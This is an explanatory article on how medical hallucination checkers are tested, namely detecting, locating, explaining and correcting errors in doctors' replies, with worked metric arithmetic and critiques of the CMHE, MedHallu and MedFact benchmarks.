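# Measuring hallucination in medical dialogue: detecting a wrong doctor's reply and explaining where it is wrong

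## What it means to detect, locate and explain an error in a doctor's reply

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer patients' medical questions and can also check answers written by other models or by doctors. In both uses, they can hallucinate, which means producing medical statements that sound right but are wrong. To measure how well a model checks answers, researchers give it a doctor's reply and ask some or all of four things: whether the reply contains an error, which words are wrong, why they are wrong, and what should replace them. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

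Suppose a patient with a heavy cold has a box of 500 mg paracetamol tablets and asks how many she can take in a day. The doctor replies, "Take one or two tablets at a time and leave at least four hours between doses. Do not take more than 12 tablets in 24 hours. Avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol." Only the 12 is wrong. The limit is 8 tablets in 24 hours, according to *Paracetamol for adults*, a page that Britain's National Health Service last reviewed in March 2026. The daily limit is separate from the minimum gap between doses, but a reader who checks only whether the reply is consistent will miss the mistake, because two tablets every four hours comes to 12 a day.

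| Task | What the model must produce | A right answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A yes/no verdict on whether the reply contains an error | Yes |
| Localisation | The sentence or phrase that is wrong | "12 tablets" |
| Explanation | A written account of what is wrong and why | The limit is 8 tablets (4 g) in 24 hours; 12 tablets is 6 g, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver |
| Correction | The sentence rewritten with the error removed | "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours." |

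Few tests cover all four. *MedErrBench* (2026), for instance, scores detection, localisation and correction separately, while the safety checker in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) must give a verdict and the reason for it.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from openly expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

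Medical papers also define hallucination differently, so two published rates may measure different things. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content a model generates as hallucination. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, call the word an "umbrella term" and list seven kinds of failure under it, including fabricated citations and failure to follow instructions. A review of 21 sources, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), did not pool their results, partly because the definitions varied so much.

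For checking a doctor's reply, it works better to define a hallucination more narrowly, as a plausible statement that contradicts medical knowledge or the patient's own information, or has no support in either. A doctor who writes "I'm not sure of the daily limit, check the packet" has not hallucinated under this definition. The word "plausible" matters because medical errors tend to use the right vocabulary and coherent reasoning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues point out that this makes them hard to recognise without expertise.

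The figure of 12 tablets contradicts medical knowledge, so a checker needs a fact from outside the conversation to catch the error. The usual limit of 8 would be right for that patient but could harm one who has said that she weighs 45 kg and has liver disease. According to the NHS page, people under 50 kg may need a lower dose, and paracetamol may not suit someone with a liver condition. In this case, part of the evidence against the doctor's reply is in what the patient wrote. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking hospital discharge summaries against patient records, uses the common names for the two types of error: factual hallucinations contradict established knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations contradict a source document. In a consultation, the source is whatever the patient has said.

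The two kinds of error can be hard to separate, because detecting a conflict with the input may also require medical knowledge. Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin although the patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy. They rightly class this as a conflict with the input, but a checker that read the notes perfectly would still miss it if it did not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

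Some statements contradict nothing but still have no basis, as when a doctor writes "since you've had this fever for five days" to a patient who never said how long it had lasted. The grading instructions in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) include a similar case, in which a doctor cites a body mass index when nobody has given a height or weight. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test built on online consultations, labels a hallucination severe only if it firmly states a fact about the patient, such as a date, a count, a test result or a medication detail, that nothing in the patient's earlier turns supports. Guesses, diagnoses and fair paraphrases do not count. The number of errors to find depends heavily on how the rule is written. Under the much stricter *LingSante MedGuard* rule, a reply is "Unsafe" whenever missing information leaves a material safety concern open, so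 even the correct 8-tablet answer might fail if the doctor never asked about the patient's liver.

In *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025) sort false medical text by where it comes from and how far it spreads. Errors occur in clinical records, misinformation circulates in public, and hallucination comes from AI, so strictly speaking only a machine hallucinates. The review also shows hallucination overlapping with the other two categories and stresses that work on all three shares methods. For a checker that sees only the text, this overlap matters more than the distinctions, because a reply that recommends twelve tablets instructs the patient to take the same overdose whether a chatbot or a GP wrote it.

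People do make mistakes of this kind. Patients with autoimmune diseases should take the drug methotrexate once a week, but a British safety notice, *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), recorded 11 reports since 2006 of serious toxicity in patients who mistakenly took it daily. Such errors, which can come down to one wrong word, had occurred at every step of treatment, including prescribing, and some of the overdoses were fatal.

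Human replies also have a practical use. Test-builders can use them as correct examples to compare with faulty ones, and can plant errors in them, knowing where each error is and what kind it is. In *Detection, Diagnosis, and Explanation*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the same yes/no question about human answers, human answers that ChatGPT had altered, and answers that a model wrote from scratch. A test like that has to apply the term "hallucination" to a statement regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

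### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a checker reads 200 replies, half of which contain an error.

| | Reply contains an error | Reply is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Checker leaves it alone | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really contain an error: 90 of 120, or 75%. Specificity is the share of correct replies that the checker leaves unflagged: 70 of 100, or 70%. (The other 30 are cases of over-flagging, the marking of correct statements as errors.) F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

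F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two parts, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. Even so, a checker that flags every reply in this set has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67 without any medical knowledge. Any F1 near 0.67 is therefore suspect on a test where half the replies contain errors. F1 also does not count correct replies that a checker rightly leaves unflagged, such as the 70 in this example.

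Test-builders choose the even split, and it doesn't reflect ordinary practice. How often doctors' replies contain an error depends on the setting and on what counts as one. As a rough guide from a neighbouring field, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* cites dispensing error rates that can exceed 1%. If 1% of 10,000 replies contain an error, the same checker catches 90 of the 100 wrong replies, but it also flags 30% of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 2,970. Only 90 of its 3,060 alarms are real, a precision of 2.9%, so someone has to look into an average of 34 alarms to find one mistake.

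The checker has not become any worse. Its recall and specificity are what they were, and only the mix of replies has changed. With *p* for the share of replies that contain an error:

precision = recall × *p* / (recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

This gives a precision of 75% at *p* = 50%, 25% at 10%, and 2.9% at 1%. To reach 75% precision at a 1% error rate with the same recall, the checker could raise at most 30 false alarms in 9,900 correct replies, a specificity of 99.7%.

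The same arithmetic applies to existing systems. Pan and colleagues tested a detector made of seven specialised models, one for each of their error types, directed by an eighth. On 131 hallucinated and 129 sound cases, it reached a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 83.2%, so it wrongly flagged about one sound answer in five. If 1% of answers were wrong, only about 4% of the answers it flagged would actually be wrong. The test may also overstate its accuracy. The hallucinated and sound cases came from different collections, with the sound cases drawn from near-ideal model answers, so they may be easier to tell apart than good and bad replies from one clinic.

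### How the four answers depend on one another

A checker's verdict on a doctor's reply can be right by luck. If half the replies in a test contain errors, flipping a coin gives the right verdict about half the time. Testing more replies reduces the effect of luck on the overall score, but it doesn't show what the checker noticed in any one reply.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason, which is worse. For example, it might answer "yes, there is an error" to the paracetamol reply but flag the four-hour gap, which is fine. The model would get full marks for detection, yet a doctor who acted on its explanation would change a correct sentence and leave the incorrect 12 in place. He, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw this often enough in the models they tested for *MedFact* to name it "correct-for-the-wrong-reason".

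A correct location rules that case out. Marking "12 tablets" implies that the reply is wrong and also identifies where, which a verdict alone does not. But the mark shows little about why the model chose that phrase. It may have been a guess, since numbers are the obvious place to look in a reply about doses, especially given how test-builders plant errors. The model may also have used the wrong limit, such as 6 tablets, or treated the tablets as the 1 g kind, for which the limit is 4. Each of these would lead to the same highlighted phrase and earn the same score as the correct reasoning.

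To explain the error well, the model needs to know the fact that the doctor got wrong, which is that the paracetamol limit is 8 tablets in 24 hours. "This dose looks high and could harm the liver" is true, but a model could write it about many paracetamol replies without knowing the limit. One way to distinguish specific explanations from generic ones is to score key-point coverage, the share of expert-listed points that an explanation contains. More careful reasoning has limited benefit because the model also needs the relevant facts. He and colleagues report that when experts reviewed the localisation failures of leading models, they attributed most of them to missing medical knowledge.

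Correcting an error is somewhat different from detecting, locating or explaining it. The correction "Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours" states the fact but not the harm of taking more. A model can also remove the error without knowing the limit, by writing "do not take more than the packet says". This advice is safe, and arguably better than giving the number, but it isn't evidence that the model knew the limit. Graders have to decide whether to accept it.

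Even when a single model gives all the answers at once, they are not always consistent. He and colleagues also found cases in which a model's written rationale contradicted its final verdict on the same text.

### What a clinician can do with a reason

An explanation such as "the limit is 8 tablets, not 12" lets a doctor check the daily limit in the paracetamol reply against the packet. If the reply is marked only with the word "error", the doctor has to recheck the single dose, the gap between doses, the daily limit, the warning about cold remedies, and the patient's history.

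This case for explanations holds only if they make the advice easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that such explanations help people who work with AI advice, but that in real-world decisions explanations rarely make checking easy enough for person and AI together to outperform either alone. Its main example is a maze in which the AI names an exit and draws the route, so a person can check the answer by following the line. A doctor can similarly check an objection that names a specific, verifiable fact, but not one as vague as "this may be unsafe for some patients". A drawn route that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out. Likewise, a doctor who finds that the model was wrong about the four-hour gap can reject that objection, but has not shown that the reply is correct.

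The reason a reply is wrong also affects what the doctor does next. In one example from the *LingSante MedGuard* report, a reply recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, and cites American guidance that excludes anyone above 190. The cited guidance does not apply to this patient, but the patient may still need a statin. A label of "unsafe" with no explanation could lead a hurried clinician to withhold a drug that the patient needs.

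People checking alarms are usually in a hurry, because real errors are rare and most alarms are false. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that clinicians override more than 90% of the drug-interaction alerts that hospital software shows them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that people dismiss true alarms too. With 34 alarms for every real error, whether anybody reads them may depend on how long each one takes to judge.

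When most warnings are correct, people seem better at telling which ones are wrong, though they still make mistakes. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), pharmacists received 77 warnings from a model and overrode 11, 10 of them correctly. They accepted the other 66, including five about prescriptions that the study's reference standard had classed as appropriate.

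## True/false tests on doctors' replies

The simplest way to test a checker is to show it a reply and ask whether the reply contains an error. Dou and colleagues do this in the detection part of their Chinese Medical Hallucination Evaluation benchmark (CMHE), which also has tasks on diagnosis and on explaining medical concepts. Each of the 2,000 detection items consists of one patient's message and one doctor's reply, both in Chinese. The prompt asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the reply contains "untrue or misleading information". Half of the replies count as wrong and half as correct, so random guessing scores about 50%.

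### Two ways to make a wrong reply

Dou and colleagues collected a model's own mistakes and also planted errors in correct text to get wrong replies for their test.

The "generated" errors came from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, after further training on cMedQA2, a Chinese collection of 108,000 medical questions with answers. The model replied to 5,000 questions from a second collection, CMD. Seven medical experts rated how reasonable the replies were on a scale from 1 to 7, with at least two experts reading each reply. The 387 lowest-rated replies became the errors.

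To plant errors, they gave ChatGPT real replies from cMedQA2 and told it to act as a "troublemaker". It was told to change up to five key parts of each reply to make it false and harmful, but to keep some true content and make the result read smoothly. Three medical professionals checked the altered replies, and 613 went into the test.

The two methods produce different flaws. Dou and colleagues report that Llama 2 had no pre-training in Chinese. Its replies were logically coherent but often contained invented medical terms. ChatGPT's altered replies had no invented terms but frequently contradicted themselves. Such a reply might tell a patient with a sprained ankle to rest it and then recommend a daily run, which a careful reader can catch with very little medical knowledge. Many of the errors that doctors make involve neither invented terms nor contradictions, such as telling a patient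 to take methotrexate every day instead of every week.

### Three models and three possible winners

Dou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and two Chinese models, Baichuan2-13B and Qwen-14B. All three date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but they clearly show how a yes/no test can mislead. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right, first overall (accuracy) and then in each group.

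| Model | All 2,000 | 1,000 correct replies | 613 altered replies | 387 generated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 56.9% | 97.4% | 25.3% | 2.0% |
| Baichuan | 55.0% | 80.7% | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 50.8% | 59.8% | 49.5% | 29.2% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen has the best accuracy, but it caught only about 8 of the 387 generated errors and 155 of the 613 altered replies, or 163 of 1,000 in total (a recall of about 16%). It got its score by answering "no" to almost everything. Because "no" is the right answer for half the test, a program that always answered "no" would score 50%.

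ChatGPT had the opposite problem. It flagged about 416 of the 1,000 wrong replies (42%) and 402 of the 1,000 correct ones (40%). A gap that small could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that ChatGPT could tell wrong replies from correct ones. All three models did worse than random guessing on the wrong replies. Dou and colleagues write that all three beat random guessing "by a considerable margin", but this is true only on the correct replies, for Baichuan and Qwen and arguably for ChatGPT.

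Which model won depends on the measure. Recalculating from the published percentages gives:

| Model | Wrong replies flagged | Correct replies flagged | Accuracy | F1 | F1 averaged over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 416 | 402 | 50.8% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan | 293 | 193 | 55.0% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 163 | 26 | 56.9% | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Qwen ranks first on accuracy. ChatGPT ranks first on ordinary F1 because it flagged the most replies, even though its verdicts were close to guesses. Baichuan ranks first in the last column, which averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong replies and one for recognising correct ones. *MedHal* (2025), a separate dataset for detecting medical hallucinations, uses this averaged score because the average penalises a model that does badly on either class.

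### Response bias

A tendency to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the text is known as response bias. It is a separate matter from the ability to tell right from wrong, and signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for yes/no experiments, offers a way to pull the two apart. Its measure of ability is

d′ = z(recall) − z(share of correct replies flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot distinguish the two groups. Qwen's d′ is −0.98 − (−1.94) = 0.96, Baichuan's is 0.32 and ChatGPT's is 0.04. A checker with a recall of 90% that flags 30% of correct replies would have a d′ of 1.8.

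On this measure Qwen was the best of the three, but it was strongly biased toward answering "no". If its threshold for "yes" were lowered until both kinds of mistake were equally common, a d′ of 0.96 would mean catching about 68% of wrong replies and flagging about 32% of correct ones. These percentages are an extrapolation that assumes two bell curves of equal width. CMHE records only one verdict per reply, so this assumption can't be checked.

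Qwen's ability to detect errors also came entirely from the altered replies. It flagged 2.0% of the generated errors and 2.6% of the correct replies, which is effectively no difference. The other two models did worse. They flagged real doctors' correct replies more often than the generated errors, which medical experts had rated the worst out of 5,000 replies. ChatGPT flagged 40% of the correct replies and 29% of the generated errors, and Baichuan flagged 19% and 8%.

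Dou and colleagues conclude that models detect faulty logic better than faulty knowledge. The results fit that conclusion, but the two groups of wrong replies also differ in other ways. Llama 2, a small model, wrote one group from scratch, while the other is edited human text, and the questions come from different collections. Perhaps Llama 2's replies read more smoothly than those of busy doctors. CMHE can't separate these explanations.

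Response bias persisted beyond the models of 2023, and training can make it worse. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes trying to improve a small safety checker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. The checker increasingly labelled replies "Safe", and its F1 on a test of drug interactions fell from 57.2% to 14.6%. The report also defines pair accuracy, a score that resists this bias. A model gets credit only when it accepts the sound reply and flags the faulty one in the same pair, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

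### Are the correct replies correct?

Medical experts checked both kinds of wrong reply in CMHE, but the paper reports no such check for the 1,000 correct ones. Dou and colleagues drew these at random from cMedQA2 and treated them as free of hallucinations. Some probably contain errors, since doctors make mistakes and answer online questions without examining the patient.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 replies labelled correct are actually wrong. A perfect checker would flag those 100, and its measured accuracy would fall to 95%. Qwen, with its recall of 16%, would catch about 16 of them, so about 16 of its 26 apparent false alarms would be right. ChatGPT would catch about 42, but it would still have 360 false alarms among the 900 sound replies, or 40%. Bad labels could therefore explain much of Qwen's small false-alarm rate but hardly any of ChatGPT's much higher one.

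This kind of check is feasible. For the benchmark in the *LingSante MedGuard* report, licensed physicians reviewed 500 random examples in each of three areas and judged between 96.0% and 99.2% of the labels correct.

### MedHallu: wrong answers that fool other models

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger yes/no test of 10,000 question-answer pairs in English. (MedHalu, with one "l", is a different dataset.) The questions come from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Each has a reference answer and a supporting passage from the abstract. Experts annotated 1,000 of the questions, and the other 9,000 have machine-generated labels.

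A model wrote the wrong answers, and other models decided which to keep:

1. Qwen2.5-14B reads the question, the passage and the reference answer, and writes a wrong answer of about the same length.
2. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) each see the wrong answer next to the reference answer, without the passage, and choose the one that they judge correct.
3. If one model picks the wrong answer, the item is "easy". If two do, it is "medium", and if all three do, it is "hard".
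4. A further model checks that the two answers do not mean the same thing.
5. If a wrong answer fools nobody or fails the check on meaning, the system revises it and tries again. After repeated failures, it keeps the attempt closest to the reference answer and labels it "easy".

This selects for errors that sound right, which suits a test of hallucination. It also means the "hard" items are ones that three particular models got wrong, and the same models later appear in the results. GPT-4o mini has an F1 of 0.446 on hard items, for example, partly because it had already got each of them wrong once. The selection can't fully explain the low scores, because Llama 3.1 8B wasn't used in it and scored only 0.372.

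The test is quite different from a consultation. It has no patient, no history and no advice to follow, so it cannot include a reply that conflicts with what the patient said. One of the example items is a plant biology question about whether mitochondria help to remodel the leaves of the lace plant.

Another question, which Pandit and colleagues class as hard, is whether vision loss in amblyopia ("lazy eye") is permanent. According to the reference answer, older people who lose sight in their good eye can recover some vision in the weak one. The wrong answer is that the loss is permanent unless treatment comes early in childhood. A model that has never seen the study behind the reference answer could accept the wrong one because it resembles familiar advice. Other items are even harder to judge on their own. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which reuses MedHallu to test grading methods, found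 many answers that make no sense without the abstract because they cite or summarise its results.

### What the MedHallu scores hide

GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.737 overall, 0.844 on easy items, 0.758 on medium ones and 0.625 on hard ones. The paper does not give the share of answers that were wrong, but half is a reasonable guess, because the least discriminating models have a precision very close to 50%. If that is right, flagging every answer as wrong would give an F1 of about 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4o's score on the hard items.

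Published F1 and precision are enough to work out recall:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

Two models with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently. GPT-4o mini has an F1 of 0.607 and a precision of 0.772, which gives a recall of 50%. Qwen2.5-3B, a much weaker model, has an F1 of 0.606 and a precision of 0.495, which gives a recall of 78%. If the test had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, GPT-4o mini flagged about 15% of the correct ones and Qwen2.5-3B about 80%. GPT-4o mini was cautious and could tell many wrong answers from correct ones. Qwen2.5-3B flagged both kinds at about the same rate, so it had no measurable ability to tell them apart.

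Pandit and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-3B, which has a higher F1 score than several larger models, as evidence that size is not necessarily linked to the ability to detect hallucinations. The example doesn't support this, because the model's F1 score comes from answering "yes" often.

The four medical models tested, all general models with extra training on medical text, did no better than the general ones. Their average F1 was 0.522, against 0.533 for the general models excluding GPT-4o. The test conditions may have lowered every model's score somewhat, because the prompt required an answer of only 0 or 1, and Pandit and colleagues did not try letting models reason step by step first.

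### One category holds three quarters of the items

The model that wrote the wrong answers could choose among four kinds of error, and it strongly preferred one of them.

| Kind of error | Items | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the question | 7,600 | The answer misunderstands the question and is irrelevant |
| Incomplete information | 1,222 | The answer leaves out essential details |
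| Wrong mechanism or pathway | 1,129 | The answer gives a false biological explanation |
| Fabricated methods or evidence | 49 | The answer invents studies, figures or outcomes |

The first kind makes up 76% of the items, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on that kind. The first two kinds, as defined, need not contain any false statement. Pandit and colleagues illustrate misinterpretation with a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis. The answer says that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A checker that looks for statements contradicting medical knowledge would be right to pass this answer, but would be marked wrong.

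The labels don't strictly follow the definitions. The amblyopia item is labelled "incomplete information", but its wrong answer contradicts the reference. The category counts therefore don't show how many of the 10,000 wrong answers make a false claim and how many only fail to address the question.

Incomplete answers seem to be the hardest to catch. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 54% of them, its lowest rate for any category. The paper's text and chart give different figures for the other three categories, and 49 fabricated items are too few for a meaningful ranking.

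Wrong answers that fooled models were also slightly closer in meaning to the reference answer, with an average similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696 for those that didn't, where 1 means identical. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. When several answers had the same meaning but different wording, either all of them or none of them tended to fool the models. This result is more telling because it suggests that the models were responding to content more than to style.

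### Supplying the facts, or allowing "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues repeated the test with the passage from the abstract added to the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.877 overall and reached 0.811 on hard items. The average for the other general models rose from 0.533 to 0.784. The medical models' average rose less, from 0.522 to 0.660, and one of them, OpenBioLLM, got worse.

The gain is consistent with missing knowledge causing many failures. But the passage comes from the same abstract as the reference answer, so the task becomes comparing two short texts. A checker reading a doctor's reply would have to find such a passage itself, and might find the wrong one. These scores are best read as an upper limit on what those models could achieve by looking things up.

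In another version, the models could answer "not sure". This also raised most scores, but the better models used the option heavily:

| Model | F1 when forced to answer | F1 with "not sure" allowed | Share given a yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 79.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9% | 76.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 69.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 66.6% | 98.4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 48.4% | 48.8% | 99.7% |

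Out of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o would leave 661 for somebody else to check. This may still be worthwhile in a clinic, where "not sure" is better than a wrong verdict, but the higher F1 comes from a checker that judges only about a third of the answers. OpenBioLLM rarely declined to answer, but its verdicts were poor. Given both the passage and the option to answer "not sure", Qwen2.5-14B reached 88.8% and still gave a verdict on 87.0% of answers, so it seems to have declined more often earlier because it lacked information.

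### Newer scores

The models in the MedHallu paper are also old. Newer results are patchy, and newer scores for CMHE's detection task are even harder to find.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a safety system for medical chatbots in which one component rates each answer's hallucination risk from 1 to 5. On 200 MedHallu questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, this component reached an F1 of 78.5% and an AUROC of 77%. The AUROC means that a randomly chosen wrong answer would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. It does not depend on the cutoff score for calling an answer wrong, so response bias can't inflate it. The component caught invented mechanisms well but was weaker on plausible errors that fitted their context.

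In *ADRD-Bench*, Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models the 12 MedHallu items that concern dementia. GPT-5.2 got 9 right, while Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-3, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, each got 10. Twelve items are too few to rank the models, since 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 95%.

Two other projects cover more items but average the results with those from other tests. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes all 10,000 items in a suite of 30 benchmarks and ranks 61 models by how often they beat one another across the suite. The *LingSante MedGuard* report, from November 2026, gives its 4-billion-parameter checker a mean accuracy of 73.9% over two tests, with a search tool available. One test uses 706 MedHallu records, and the other measures whether a model notices that none of the options in an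 exam question is correct.

None of these is a full MedHallu score for a leading model of late 2026. The same LingSante report also tests some recent models on its own yes/no task, in which every question comes with one safe and one unsafe reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an F1 of 87.6% on safety problems in general health conversations, but only 57.2% on drug interactions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 47.8%. These scores are not comparable with those from CMHE, but they are reason not to assume that today's models fail as ChatGPT did in 2024, or that they have stopped failing on prescriptions.

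### What a "yes" leaves out

When ChatGPT altered a reply for CMHE, it also had to list every change, with the original wording and the replacement. The detection score doesn't use this record of the errors. If a reply contains four planted errors, a model gets the same mark whether it finds all four, finds only one, or finds none and flags a correct sentence instead. The score also gives a fatal overdose the same weight as a harmless error.

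ChatGPT flagged 402 of the 1,000 correct replies as wrong. If the labels are right, each of those flags was mistaken, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT would stop making such mistaken objections when a reply also contained a real error. At the same rate, mistaken objections alone would lead it to flag about 402 of the 1,000 wrong replies, and it flagged 416. Nearly all of those 416 flags may have had nothing to do with the real errors, and a yes/no answer doesn't show whether they did.

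## Tests that ask for the wrong phrase

A location test gives a model credit only for picking out the error that is really there, so a mistaken objection to a faulty text earns nothing. He and colleagues built MedFact to score each answer twice, once for the verdict and once for the location. (Another Chinese dataset called *MedFact*, also from 2025, collects claims from answers that language models wrote.)

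MedFact has 2,116 health texts in Chinese, half of them correct and half containing one error. Most come from a company's unpublished medical encyclopedia, and the rest from its question-and-answer pages and forums. Encyclopedia articles involve no patient, so most of the errors contradict general medical knowledge rather than something a patient said.

Some errors are easy to spot, like a list of varicose vein symptoms that includes "intermittent cardiac arrest". Others require exact knowledge, like a definition of a low white-cell count that puts the cutoff at 2 billion cells per litre instead of 4 billion. About 89% of the errors are medical. The rest include invented citations and biased remarks, and one text credits Steve Jobs with discovering a hereditary cause of kidney stones in 1976. He et al. describe their material as real-world text, but someone presumably added the Steve Jobs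 error deliberately.

### Choosing and scoring the texts

Seven language models first voted on which of 27,116 texts to discard as too simple, too obscure or badly formed, while medical professionals checked samples of their choices. That left 6,405 texts. Three licensed professionals judged each one correct or incorrect, and for the incorrect ones they also marked the exact wrong words and suggested a correction. He et al. then removed near-duplicates and every text that all seven models had classified correctly, and used models to reword the rest. After a final review by professionals, 2,116 texts remained.

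Removing the easy texts makes the test better at separating strong models, but it also lowers their scores. The seven models used for filtering, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in the results, and they had all judged every removed text correctly. Other models and the human professionals who took the test would probably have judged some of the removed texts correctly too, but they may have got others wrong. The comparison between people and models therefore somewhat favors people.

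MedFact prompts models for a verdict and an explanation, but doesn't have them highlight the wrong phrase. GPT-4o then grades whether the explanation identifies the error that the professionals marked. On a random tenth of the answers from three models, GPT-4o and human experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). MedFact's location score therefore also roughly measures explanation quality, and a model may be able to get credit by mentioning the right phrase among other objections.

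### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The table gives results for eight of the models and the average for three professionals. The F1 scores are as published, and the counts were calculated from the published precision and recall. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Checker | Detection F1 | Localisation F1 | Wrong texts flagged (of 1,058) | Real error named | Correct texts flagged (of 1,058) |
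|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.752 | 0.701 | 778 | 697 | 233 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 0.714 | 0.671 | 807 | 734 | 395 |
| XiaoYi | 0.713 | 0.676 | 806 | 743 | 398 |
| Grok-4 | 0.695 | 0.248 | 921 | 245 | 671 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.690 | 0.547 | 847 | 606 | 550 |
| o3 | 0.689 | 0.646 | 948 | 860 | 746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.674 | 0.526 | 843 | 592 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.666 | 0.600 | 1,027 | 883 | 1,000 |
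| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.520 | 0.460 | 401 | 341 | 84 |

A model's localisation score can't be higher than its detection score, because the model gets no credit for naming an error in a text it has called correct. The size of the drop from detection to localisation varies between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are level on detection, but o3 named the real error in 860 texts and Claude in 606. XiaoYi, which has the best localisation score, is a medical model from Xunfei Healthcare, where He and colleagues work. It was not one of the seven models used for filtering.

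A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as happened with one text about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder. According to the text, patients usually have fairly mild high blood pressure, which the professionals corrected to persistent, treatment-resistant high blood pressure. Qwen3-235B labelled that sentence "likely correct" and instead flagged a later statement that low potassium can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. By the end of its answer, it was calling this atrial fibrillation, a different condition. Its overall verdict of "incorrect" still earned full marks for detection.

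Verdicts like this make up 30% of GPT-4o's detections on the wrong texts (251 of 843), 28% of Claude's and 9% of o3's. The professionals also gave such verdicts, in about 10% of cases.

The published localisation scores are more lenient than they look. If a model flags a faulty text for the wrong reason, the scoring counts a missed error but no false alarm. (The published precision figures can be reproduced only with this rule.) Claude's localisation precision is 52%, for example, but someone reading through the 1,397 texts it flagged would find that it named a real error in 606 of them, or 43%.

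He and colleagues also found that models judged sensational fake health stories more accurately than sober encyclopedia entries, while their scores for locating the wrong phrase varied less with style. An alarming tone may suggest that something in a text is false, but it doesn't show which fact is wrong.

### Grok-4's missing explanations

Among the models in the table, Grok-4 has the third-best detection score and by far the worst localisation score. It flagged 921 of the wrong texts and, according to GPT-4o's grading, named the real error in 245 of them. If that grading is right, Grok-4 flagged nearly three quarters of those texts for something other than the real error.

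The numbers don't quite fit that reading. Grok-4 flagged 63% of the correct texts, so mistaken objections alone should have led it to flag about 63% of the wrong ones. If it also noticed the real error in 23% of the wrong texts, and the two things happened independently, the share of wrong texts flagged should have been

1 − (1 − 0.63) × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 72%

The actual share was 87%, or about 160 texts more than calculated. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the actual share for Claude, GPT-4o and the professionals, so Grok-4 may well have noticed more errors than its explanations got credit for.

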